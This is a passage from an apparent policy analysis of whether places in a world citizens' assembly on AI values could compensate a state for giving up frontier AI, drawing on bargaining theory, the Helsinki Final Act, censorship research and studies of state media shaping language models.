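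An assembly has a stronger claim to set the thresholds, which companies now set for themselves. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* treats the acceptable level of risk as a question of values, and scientists have no special right to answer that for everyone else. But a government that trusts an assembly to report honestly on a rival may still not want it to decide how much risk the government's own companies can take.

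## Reply two: credit at home and a stronger hand abroad

A prime minister who signs a restraint deal will have to defend it at the next election. If the deal gave the country's citizens forty places in a world assembly, the prime minister could tell voters that it won them a say in how AI behaves, and some might be grateful. Their gratitude would be worth something to the government, even though it cannot trade the places.

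A prime minister might also use citizens in the negotiations, by telling the leading AI states that people at home will not accept a poor offer. If the leading states believe this, they may offer more. For this to work, voters must be able to stop the deal, though they need not be grateful.

### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign leaders and at another with legislators, party figures, interest groups and officials at home. A foreign partner who dislikes the result can walk away, and a leader who disappoints the people at the domestic table can lose office.

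Putnam calls approval at home "ratification", whether or not it involves a formal vote. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the IMF. A side's win-set is the set of all agreements that would get approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. In each country, some powerful officials already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it past their colleagues. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public but privately welcomed the pressure.

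The summit also linked issues in a way that could win over opponents at home, as tying farm trade to industrial goods did. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. Some Americans who opposed higher oil prices would have accepted them in return for more export jobs, which depended on faster growth abroad.

Citizen participation could work the same way. Suppose the forgoing state's parliament has 200 members and 101 must approve the deal. Chips and cheap access win 97 votes. A small party with six members will vote for the deal only if ordinary people get a say in AI values. The deal then passes only if it includes the forty places, even though the finance ministry thinks they are worth almost nothing.

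This is probably the best case for the places, but it depends on a close vote and on a party that has no easier way to get what it wants. The prime minister could offer that party a national citizens' assembly on AI, which needs no treaty. Only a foreign deal can provide influence over foreign models, but an advisory assembly would provide little of it.

### What the voters are rewarding

Leaders may also sign agreements to show voters how they have behaved. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) make this argument about trade in *Why Democracies Cooperate More*. Voters notice when prices rise, but they can't easily tell whether the cause is the world market or tariffs their government raised to please an industry. They may therefore vote out a leader who did nothing wrong.

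A trade agreement helps such a leader because it is a public promise to keep tariffs down. If the leader breaks it, foreign governments or the monitoring body will complain, and voters are more likely to hear about this than about a quiet change in tariffs. Autocrats have less to gain from reassuring voters, so we would expect them to sign fewer agreements. Since the Second World War, democracies have in fact been about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements, and pairs of democracies about four times as likely as pairs of autocracies.

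The pattern fits the theory but does not prove that voters' gratitude causes it. The theory also assumes that voters want lower tariffs than their leader does. Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, criticised an earlier model by the same three researchers on related grounds. Dai found that whether two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do depends on what the decision makers want.

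A restraint deal could reassure voters in much the same way, if they want restraint more than their leader does. Voters can't see what a start-up is training in a data centre, but inspectors can, and the other signatories would complain about a violation. The forty places wouldn't add to this reassurance, because voters can't learn from them whether their own government has kept its promise.

The polls that Hendrix compared show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast or should slow down, and many would support a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that, in the summer of 2025, about 67% favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, while 16% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for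 an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, although the institute campaigns for limits on such systems.

Giving up frontier AI permanently is a bigger step than pausing it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies, and they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative, including a ban. A leader who agreed to a permanent ban might go further than most of these voters want.

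Where voters do want restraint, a leader's advisers could easily count the same credit twice. Suppose 60% of voters in the invented country approve of a deal that offers only chips and cheap access, and 62% approve once the forty places are added. The places then account for only two points of the leader's approval, since the leader would have had the other 60 without them.

If the cabinet would give up $200 million a year for each extra point, the places are worth $400 million, a fifth of the $2 billion the deal lacks. The places would have to add ten points to close the gap. Voters' approval of restraint still matters to the cabinet, but it reduces the cabinet's loss from restraint and so belongs in $C$. The leading states get that benefit without offering anyone a place in an assembly.

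Nobody seems to have run that comparison. The nearest evidence is about whom people trust to decide. Respondents in the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites another survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over both the federal government and industry to set guardrails for AI. These answers don't show what people think of a lottery, but a leader seeking public approval might do better to announce a scientific inspectorate.

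American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in a forgoing state, since the United States would be one of the countries making the offer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who think AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, though 52% said such products made them nervous. Southeast Asian countries remain among the most optimistic. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a survey in which the demand for restraint came mainly from English-speaking countries, where people already judged the technology harmful, while continental Europeans started from a different demand.

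A leader in Malaysia or Indonesia might therefore lose votes by giving up frontier AI and need to show voters something in return. But voters who expect AI to make them better off would probably be more impressed by cheap access to good models than by a few fellow citizens getting to vote on how those models behave.

### What leaders have gained from assemblies

Rose argues that governments gain politically by listening to the public. Public anxiety about AI has become a liability for them, in Rose's view, and they could ease it by letting people help set priorities. Rose's most striking evidence is from Taiwan, where citizens' trust increased from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 alongside Audrey Tang's digital consultations and other reforms.

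That comparison probably makes the consultations look more effective than they were, because Taiwan elected a new government in 2016 and its early success against Covid-19 made its leaders popular in 2020. Taiwan's government also ran the consultations itself, so any gratitude would naturally go to it. If a world assembly listens to forty citizens, people at home may thank the assembly rather than their own government.

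Europe has much more experience with assemblies chosen by lottery. Youngs (2026) reports in *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies* that nearly all major European cities now have some kind of deliberative process, and that Paris and the east of Belgium have permanent assemblies. The European Commission regularly convenes panels of citizens from across the continent. Public authorities increasingly act on what these groups recommend, and parties from the far left to the far right support them.

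Yet the sense that democracy is in trouble has persisted and may have worsened. Youngs writes about the health of democracy, not which politicians won votes, and things might have been worse without the assemblies. But if assemblies regularly made governments popular, some sign of it should be visible by now.

Youngs also notes that the media rarely cover the spread of assemblies. That alone would limit the credit a leader gets, because voters can't reward what they haven't heard of. A world assembly on AI would get more attention when it opened, though perhaps not by the third or fourth year of a ban. And if every party supports assemblies, a leader who promises one doesn't stand out much from the opposition.

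An assembly can also become a credible critic of the leader who called it, as President Macron's did. In 2019 he asked its 150 members to propose ways of cutting France's emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". His government later dropped or weakened several of them. At their last session, in February 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

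He at least had the power to keep his promise. A prime minister who tells voters they now have a say in AI values is relying on foreign companies to listen. If OpenAI or Anthropic rejects what the assembly recommends, the opposition will ask what the country got in exchange for its start-up. The prime minister can blame the companies, but that means admitting that the voters' say was not worth much.

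Election campaigns may even make a deal harder to sign. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) shows that a leader whom voters favour as a tough negotiator may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, if voters choose the candidate they expect to do best in future. This is presumably because voters have less need of a tough negotiator once there is nothing left to negotiate. A prime minister who is popular for standing up to the leading AI states could have the same reason to keep the talks going past election day.

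### Consultation under authoritarian rule

Authoritarian leaders don't need to win fair elections, but they too care whether people are content. According to research described in a review in the French magazine La Vie des idées (2026), such governments consult the public to preserve authoritarian rule, because consultation lets them collect information and calm possible unrest without giving up control. Still, people in China who care about a particular issue can use online platforms to influence officials' decisions, within narrow limits.

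In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), the political scientist Rory Truex tested whether this makes people more satisfied. Truex ran a survey experiment that showed a randomly chosen group of Chinese internet users the new online portals through which citizens can take part in the work of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. People who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and felt the government was more responsive.

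However, only less educated people who were otherwise excluded from politics became more satisfied. Better educated and better connected people did not, perhaps because they already knew about the portals or doubted that officials would read what they wrote. A survey experiment also captures a first impression, because someone who has just learned that a portal exists has not yet written to it and waited for an answer.

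A government like China's could try to earn the same sort of credit from a world assembly. State television could announce that the country had won 170 places, more than almost any other, and some viewers would be pleased whether or not the 170 members changed anything.

But the portals give Beijing much more than an assembly would. Chinese officials choose which laws to ask about, read the answers first and decide what to do with them. In a world assembly, foreigners would set the questions, and the answers would reach everyone at the same time. Beijing can also keep running its portals without signing anything, so a restraint deal would add only whatever credit the assembly brought beyond what the portals already bring.

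Even a consultation that a government controls carries some risk for it. The Wilson Center's *Listening and Learning* points out that China's consultations give people who want policy changes something to organise around. If a consultation in Geneva got out of hand, officials couldn't close it as they can a domestic one.

### How tied hands can bring a better offer

Telling foreign governments that citizens will accept no less is an old negotiating tactic. Schelling explained why it can work: "The power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions." During the Panama Canal talks, for example, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would need the votes of at least 67 senators. Panama had a reason not to ask for further concessions, because they might lose the treaty those votes.

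The invented case shows how much this might be worth. The forgoing state gains safety worth 3 billion dollars a year and gives up 10 billion, so its cabinet will accept any payment of 7 billion or more. Suppose the leading AI states would pay up to 11 billion rather than see the project go ahead. If neither side has any other constraint, they settle halfway, at 9 billion, and each gains 2 billion.

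Now suppose that the forgoing state's parliament has to approve the deal, and everyone knows the lowest payment it will accept.

| Parliament's minimum | Payment agreed | Forgoing state's gain | Leading states' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

If parliament would accept 8 billion, it makes no difference, because the two sides were going to settle on 9 anyway. If it insists on 10, the country earns an extra billion. The leading states would rather pay 9, but they pay 10 because they know parliament would reject less. If parliament insists on 12, there is no deal, although both governments wanted one.

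Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of trade talks. Without elections, a negotiator gains from a legislature that resists concessions, but only if it isn't too hawkish. Elections change the result because the leader can't be sure what the next legislature will accept. Greater division between the leader and the legislature then makes a failed ratification more likely and weakens the leader's influence over the foreign government.

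A small change to the example shows how uncertainty does this. Suppose there is a 60% chance that parliament will accept 9 and a 40% chance that it will insist on 10. The leading states gain 1 for certain if they offer 10. Offering 9 gives them a 60% chance of gaining 2, or 1.2 on average, so they offer 9. The forgoing state also gains 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would have gained with no parliament to satisfy.

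A prime minister whose parliament will insist on 10 has to prove it, because the leading states know that one whose parliament would accept 9 has every reason to say the same.

They also have legislatures of their own. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. If the Senate refused to pay more than 9.5 and the forgoing state's parliament refused to accept less than 10, the talks would fail. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, models negotiations in which both sides face such constraints. A negotiator with a tight constraint gets a better deal if the other side's is loose or moderate. But when the sides are unsure of each other's constraints, they may delay so long that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained.

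Real negotiators seem to benefit sometimes. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that EU institutions give their negotiators. Theoretical support for the tactic has also grown somewhat. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, notes that most models assume that a legislature always faces a final offer. If a "no" vote reopens the talks instead, legislators can reject a deal they would otherwise have accepted and wait for a better one. Humphreys finds that this helps the negotiator in a wide range of cases, except when negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide.

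### Who could block the deal

All of these results require somebody at home who can block the agreement. If a purely advisory world assembly replaces parliament in the example, the payment returns to 9. The forty members may find 9 insulting, but the treaty takes effect anyway. The leading states lose nothing by ignoring them, and the prime minister can't credibly claim to need their consent.

The timing doesn't work either. The deal creates the assembly, so there are no members to object while the two sides are negotiating the compensation. Members could matter later, if the deal came up for renewal. Forty respected people who came home and campaigned against it might turn public opinion, which Putnam would count as part of ratification. The leading states would then have to worry about the forgoing state's voters and parliament, just as they would if a newspaper had run the campaign.

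Citizens could limit which deals a government can accept if its own laws let them. Suppose the country passes a law that no AI treaty takes effect until a national citizens' assembly has approved it, and the members are known to want at least 10 billion. The government now gets 10 billion instead of 9 because it can't tell the members how to vote. If it could order them to approve 9 billion, the leading states would insist that it do so.

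This is an exception to the claim that citizen participation gives a government no leverage. A government can't sell a vote it doesn't control, but the vote can still help it in negotiations because both sides need a deal that will pass. How much it helps depends on the minimum the members will accept. If they want 12, the government's own law has ruled out a deal.

But the leading states can't offer this kind of participation as compensation. The country can pass the law without their permission, and they would prefer it didn't, because the law costs them a billion a year.

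They could in theory give the world assembly itself the power to reject the deal. A single country's six or forty members could not block it alone, so its government could point only to what the majority might do. Most of the world's people live in countries with no frontier AI project, and a majority of the members might well demand better terms for those countries. Those governments would then have a strong reason to want the assembly, even if none of their own citizens sat in it, and the leading states would have an equally strong reason to keep it advisory.

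## Reply three: channels that weaken rival states' control of their narratives

A government might care more about a rival's citizens having seats in a world assembly than about its own citizens having them. About 170 of the 1,000 members would come from China, where the state limits political content in newspapers, websites and chatbots. If some of them spoke freely, and a widely used AI model then gave answers that Beijing suppresses, governments in Washington, Tokyo or Taipei might be pleased, even though they would control none of the 170.

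Governments might not even want to control an AI's answers. Chinese users would probably dismiss an answer if they learned that Washington had dictated it, but they might trust a rule that other Chinese people had helped to write.

### How a censored opinion could travel home

Five things would have to happen, each depending on the one before:

1. People from the censored country take part and say what they think.
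2. The assembly adopts a rule they argued for, for example that a model must answer questions about any government equally frankly in every language.
3. Developers train their models to follow the rule.
4. People in the censored country can use one of those models.
5. They ask it about politics, believe the answer and pass it on.

If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works about 3% of the time. A rival government that would pay $20 billion a year for the full effect should then value the channel at about $600 million, less than a third of the $2 billion shortfall in the invented deal. The figures are made up, but a chain this long loses most of its value even when no single step looks hopeless.

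Chinese members might also sincerely agree with their government, as Chinese respondents in the UN survey tended to do about its veto. Members who have read state media all their lives might ask for models to present Beijing's account of Taiwan or Tibet more respectfully, and if the assembly agreed, it would help Beijing.

### State influence on what AI models say about China

China already regulates chatbots' answers. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or harms national unity. If a foreign service reaches users in China without complying, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it.

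*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, and 20 harmless topics for comparison. It checked for omissions as well as refusals. In the clearest cases, the system returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that interpret images, partly with pictures that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. As its title suggests, these models have moved from refusing to answer towards answering in terms that suit the state. This is harder for a user to notice than an error message, which at least shows that the topic is sensitive.

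American models also show signs of Chinese state influence, although no Chinese official regulates them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence to the models' training text. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long runs of words from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

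About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

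Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

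Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model in this way, so the researchers compared languages instead. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then read the answers in unlabelled pairs and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

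The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in the local language instead of English. This is only a correlation, and the Chinese results have other possible explanations. For example, people who write freely in Chinese may be kinder to China than people who write in English. But language alone can't easily explain why scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers more than other state-controlled news on the same events. The researchers repeated the main tests of commercial models on newer ones and got similar results.

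A rival government therefore has something to gain, because a rule about equal frankness could make a model's answers differ less between languages. But an assembly would work on a written specification, and the Chinese state is working on the training data, where it can publish as much free text as it likes without having any seats in the assembly.

### The Helsinki Final Act

Western governments once accepted a channel of this kind as part of what they got in return for a security agreement. In July 1973, 35 states opened the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other country in Europe.

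The Soviet Union proposed the conference because it wanted the West to accept the borders and political order that had existed in Eastern Europe since the Second World War. Badalassi and Snyder write in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* that West European governments agreed to take part if the agenda included human rights, cultural exchange, contacts between people and the flow of information. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the French president that he favoured wider contacts, but if anyone raised these matters "to shake our social regime, our answer will be a strong 'no'".

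Both sides' demands went into CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), which the leaders signed in Helsinki on August 1. The states promised to treat one another's frontiers as inviolable and to stay out of one another's internal affairs. They also promised to respect human rights and to "facilitate the freer and wider dissemination of information of all kinds". The more concrete commitments included encouraging more places to sell foreign newspapers and giving resident foreign journalists multiple-entry visas.

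Many people in the West thought the Helsinki agreement was a bad bargain, which the research institute CEPA sums up as recognition of the Soviet empire's frontiers in return for unenforceable promises on human rights. Pap (2025), in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, recalls that Henry Kissinger, then the American Secretary of State, said the Soviets could write the promises on information and contacts "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make.

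Soviet newspapers then printed the text of the Helsinki Final Act. Several months later, the physicist Yuri Orlov announced a group in Moscow to monitor whether the government was keeping its promises. Similar groups formed in other Soviet republics, and in Czechoslovakia dissidents including Václav Havel launched Charter 77. *The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that the Final Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communism in the Eastern bloc, and that the agreement gave opponents of these governments a common platform. The states had also agreed to keep meeting, so Western diplomats could raise violations in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna over the next fourteen years.

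The KGB declared Orlov's monitoring group illegal in May 1976, and the authorities later arrested him and several others. According to research by Douglas Selvage that Pap describes, the security services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc by 1980–82. But they could not break up the network of supporters abroad, and their governments' need for Western economic help and arms control agreements limited the repression.

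Historians still disagree about how much the Final Act mattered. In his introduction to a set of reviews in Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), Vladislav Zubok doubts that human rights activism did much to bring down Soviet communism. He puts more weight on Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise he calls "the strangest accident in Soviet history", and on the failure of Gorbachev's reforms. Another reviewer, Gottfried Niedhart, sees insufficient proof that the Final Act was crucial in undermining the communist governments.

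In *The Final Act*, Michael Cotey Morgan also disputes the usual summary of Helsinki as an exchange of borders for human rights. He argues that the agreement set rules for revising the status quo instead of cementing it. States could still change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement. On this reading, the West gave up less than the agreement's critics feared.

Even so, Helsinki is good evidence against the claim that governments value a say only for the leverage it brings. Western governments asked for freer movement of people and ideas, spent nearly two years negotiating over it, and could not have given orders to Orlov or Havel. But diplomats wrote those clauses and citizens used them later, so the precedent supports bargaining for access to a rival's public more than giving that public seats. The West also gave up fairly little by accepting the borders, since nobody was planning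 to move them by force, whereas a state that gives up an AI industry loses a good deal more.

### Do such channels change minds?

East Germany should have been an easy place for an outside channel to weaken the state's control of its narrative, because most East Germans could watch West German television, which was in their own language and reported critically on their government. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested whether it turned them against the regime by comparing them with people in the district around Dresden, which the signal barely reached but which was otherwise much like the rest of the country.

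Their data came from a secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in the year before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere. Hills and distance from the transmitters determined who could watch, so the comparison avoids the problem that people who already disliked the regime might have watched more.

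Watching West German television raised support for the East German regime by 11% to 15%. Viewers were also noticeably happier with how they could spend their free time, which suggests they mostly watched for entertainment and found life under communism easier to bear. In the Dresden district, people in counties without reception applied to leave the country at more than twice the rate of people in counties with at least partial reception.

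East German officials eventually noticed that Western television could help the regime. In the 1960s, party youth squads had torn down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. In August 1988, the leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private satellite dishes. Local officials in one town had pleaded to keep an illegal dish, reporting that residents had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. They may have exaggerated to keep the dish.

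The survey covered only young people, and it measured their opinions when the regime still looked stable. West German television might still have helped the 1989 protests spread by showing people that others were marching. Kern later studied this and concluded that television did not help spur the protests, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

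Chinese students were not very interested in foreign news either, at least at first. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for getting past the state's internet controls. Nearly half of those given access never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

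Some students also received small rewards over four months for visiting Western news sites. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They knew more about events that the state had censored, trusted the government less and were more likely to want its institutions to change. On a combined ranking of these outcomes, access plus rewards moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. These students were no more likely to plan to protest, but more of them planned to leave for graduate school abroad.

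The news did not spread far. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang conclude from a simple model that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, but might not if all of them also got the encouragement. Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that "we need to tell people where to look."

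AI could partly overcome this lack of interest. A student who would never open a foreign newspaper might ask a chatbot for help with an economics essay and get an uncensored paragraph about the Chinese economy. Some Chinese-speaking users do ask ChatGPT political questions, and Waight and colleagues collected real examples. But most of what people want from a chatbot is probably closer to West German television's game shows than to its political magazines. A foreign model that wrote their job applications and translated their favourite songs might make them more content with the government that let them use it.

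Assembly members could provide the encouragement by coming home and telling people what to ask. But they would be doing in public what their government most wanted to prevent, which could put their families there at risk.

### How the rival would respond

The channel benefits one government at its rival's expense, and the rival has to agree to the deal. Suppose the United States and China would each gain 3 from an agreement to hold back. Adding the assembly gives the United States another 1 but reduces China's gain by 4. China would then lose 1 by signing, so it would refuse. The United States could pay China to accept, but the two would be dividing a total gain of 3 instead of 6, so both could do better by leaving the assembly out.

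If the channel is worth $g$ to one side and costs the other $l$, it changes the total by

$$g - l$$

A channel that weakens a rival state's control of its narrative adds value to a deal only if the side that wants it gains more than the other side loses. That seems unlikely when the other side is an authoritarian government. The US government might like Chinese people to hear a franker account of their history, but Chinese leaders might see that as a threat to their hold on power, and they would demand a great deal of money or chips to accept it.

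If the forgoing state itself censors its media, the forty places harm its government's interests, so $V$ falls below zero.

A rival could also sign and then block the channel by refusing to let its citizens attend or by blocking the AI domestically. When Chen and Yang ran their experiment, China was blocking 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites, including Google and YouTube, and 9 of the 20 leading news sites. They cite an older estimate that about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for tools to get around such blocks. With a billion users, that would be 30 million people, many of whom probably hear uncensored news already. OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered their models in mainland China, so a better specification for ChatGPT or Claude would reach few people there.

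If a rival can easily block the channel, the assembly is less threatening to it, but the channel is worth less to everyone else by about the same amount. A treaty could require China to admit foreign models, but Beijing would then probably insist that they follow Chinese content rules, and the version people in China used would omit whatever the assembly had added.

### Influence in the other direction

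A channel between two countries can carry either government's message. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that DeepSeek's bias was 40 percentage points worse in English than in Chinese. If the bias came only from Chinese training text, it should have been at least as strong in Chinese. The developer may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, in line with Beijing's propaganda abroad, but the study calls this speculative and cannot rule out other explanations.

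Governments other than China's could also do this. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media around the world and raises the question of how such material affects AI systems that train on news or look it up.

These governments could also work through an assembly. If Beijing instructed its 170 members, they could press for a rule that models should respect each state's official position on its own territory. Many other delegations with disputed borders would find this reasonable. If the rule were adopted, developers would apply it in Taipei as well as in Shanghai, and Taiwan's government could hardly block models its people use every day. A democracy that hopes to reach a rival's public through AI therefore takes a larger risk than the rival does, because its own public is more open to outside influence.

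Like the other benefits of a world lottery, the channel would be available to a mid-sized state whether or not it signed. It is a reward for signing only for a state whose signature decides whether the assembly exists.

### When the rival wants something else more

Helsinki worked as issue linkage. Suppose acceptance of the borders was a gain of 6 for Moscow and a loss of 2 for the West. Suppose also that the promises on information and human rights were a gain of 3 for the West, and that Moscow expected to lose 1 from them. Moscow then expected a net gain of 5 and the West a net gain of 1, so both signed. If Moscow had expected to lose 8 from the promises, it would have faced a net loss of 2 and would not have signed.

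The exchange depended partly on what Soviet leaders expected. In Zubok's account of Morgan's argument, Brezhnev and his colleagues apparently concluded that they had enough authoritarian control to withstand outside pressure. Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief, was one of very few who saw that Soviet society would not be ready for so much openness for at least another decade, but he still supported the agreement.

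Other governments were more cautious. Pap describes research by Mëhill Kaba showing that Albania stayed out of the conference partly because its leaders recognised that stability at home required isolation. According to Zubok, China's leaders have always resisted the Final Act's principles. They have also had fifty years to study what happened to the signatories, so they would probably consider a similar promise much more harmful to them than Brezhnev did.

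They might still accept one if they wanted something badly enough. According to Oliver Bange in the same collection, Moscow made a second exchange in the 1980s, when Gorbachev's government made concessions on human rights to get what it wanted in talks on military security. The East German secret police regarded this as a sell-out. A Chinese leadership that feared losing control of AI, or needed foreign chips to keep its economy growing, might similarly let some citizens attend an assembly and admit a few foreign AI models. It would try to keep both concessions small, and would be agreeing to them mainly to get the chips.

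The channel is more likely to prevent a deal if its supporters advertise it. A president who tells voters that the assembly will weaken Beijing's control over its people makes the assembly more valuable at home but less acceptable to Beijing. Brezhnev had said in advance what he would do if he thought the purpose was to weaken such control.

If China didn't sign, other countries would suffer too. In the invented case, signing gives the cabinet safety worth $6 billion a year, but only if the leading AI states also hold back. If the assembly made China ten percentage points less likely to hold back, the cabinet's expected gain would fall by $600 million a year, about as much as the whole channel was worth to the enthusiastic rival in the earlier example.

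## What governments sought in 2025 and 2026, and what the offer is worth to each kind

No government appears to have received an offer like the invented cabinet's. Since 2025, however, many have had to decide what they want from the countries that lead in AI. Their spending and their requests at international meetings suggest what they would accept as compensation for restraint.

### The access cut-off of June 2026

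In 2026 Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version for the public. The US government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy (2026) recounts this in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study of countries with some economic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

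American users lost access too. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that the order was an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The order concerned who could use the models, so a say in how the models behave would not have protected foreign governments, whether diplomats or citizens held it. To keep their access, those governments needed something that Washington did not want to lose.

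### Advice to middle powers

Winter-Levy suggests that the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both a reason and the means to restrict its best models. A middle power's best option may then be to hold a chokepoint, a position in the supply chain where others can't easily replace it. Winter-Levy finds this leverage useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

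Europe, Japan and South Korea already have such a position because they supply chip-making machines, memory chips and materials that American technology companies need. But Brookings advises them not to use these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It recommends that they have enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination, and that they be able to switch suppliers. For example, countries could stockpile chips together and keep open models as a fallback.

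The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the bargaining formula, a country's share depends on what the other side would lose if the talks failed, whether or not anyone mentions that loss. A Dutch or Korean negotiator may never need to threaten anything, since the Americans already know they rely on Dutch machines and Korean memory chips.

Winter-Levy also lists what governments and analysts have proposed so far: building national models, pooling resources with other countries, controlling a chokepoint, adopting AI faster, or betting on a new kind of technology. The list does not include a say in the values of other countries' models.

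Governments' spending fits this. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres), backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money. Japan is backing Noetra, a venture that plans to train models for robots and factories on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. According to its science ministry, South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. All of this raises $C$, the cost of giving up frontier AI, for the countries whose restraint matters most after that of the United States and China.

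The leading states are competing for governments' signatures. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, and the European Union joined in late June 2026 after France initially opposed it. In July China launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both.

According to Brookings, Reuters then reported on a draft State Department letter warning countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Still, the draft suggests that some American officials think it is worth pressing governments for exclusive membership. A government can give or withhold its membership, as it can a vote it controls.

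### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The UN's page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, promises every country "a seat at the table". Charities, companies and universities could also register, but individuals acting solely in a personal capacity could not attend, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Someone chosen by lottery, who speaks for no organisation, would therefore have had trouble getting in.

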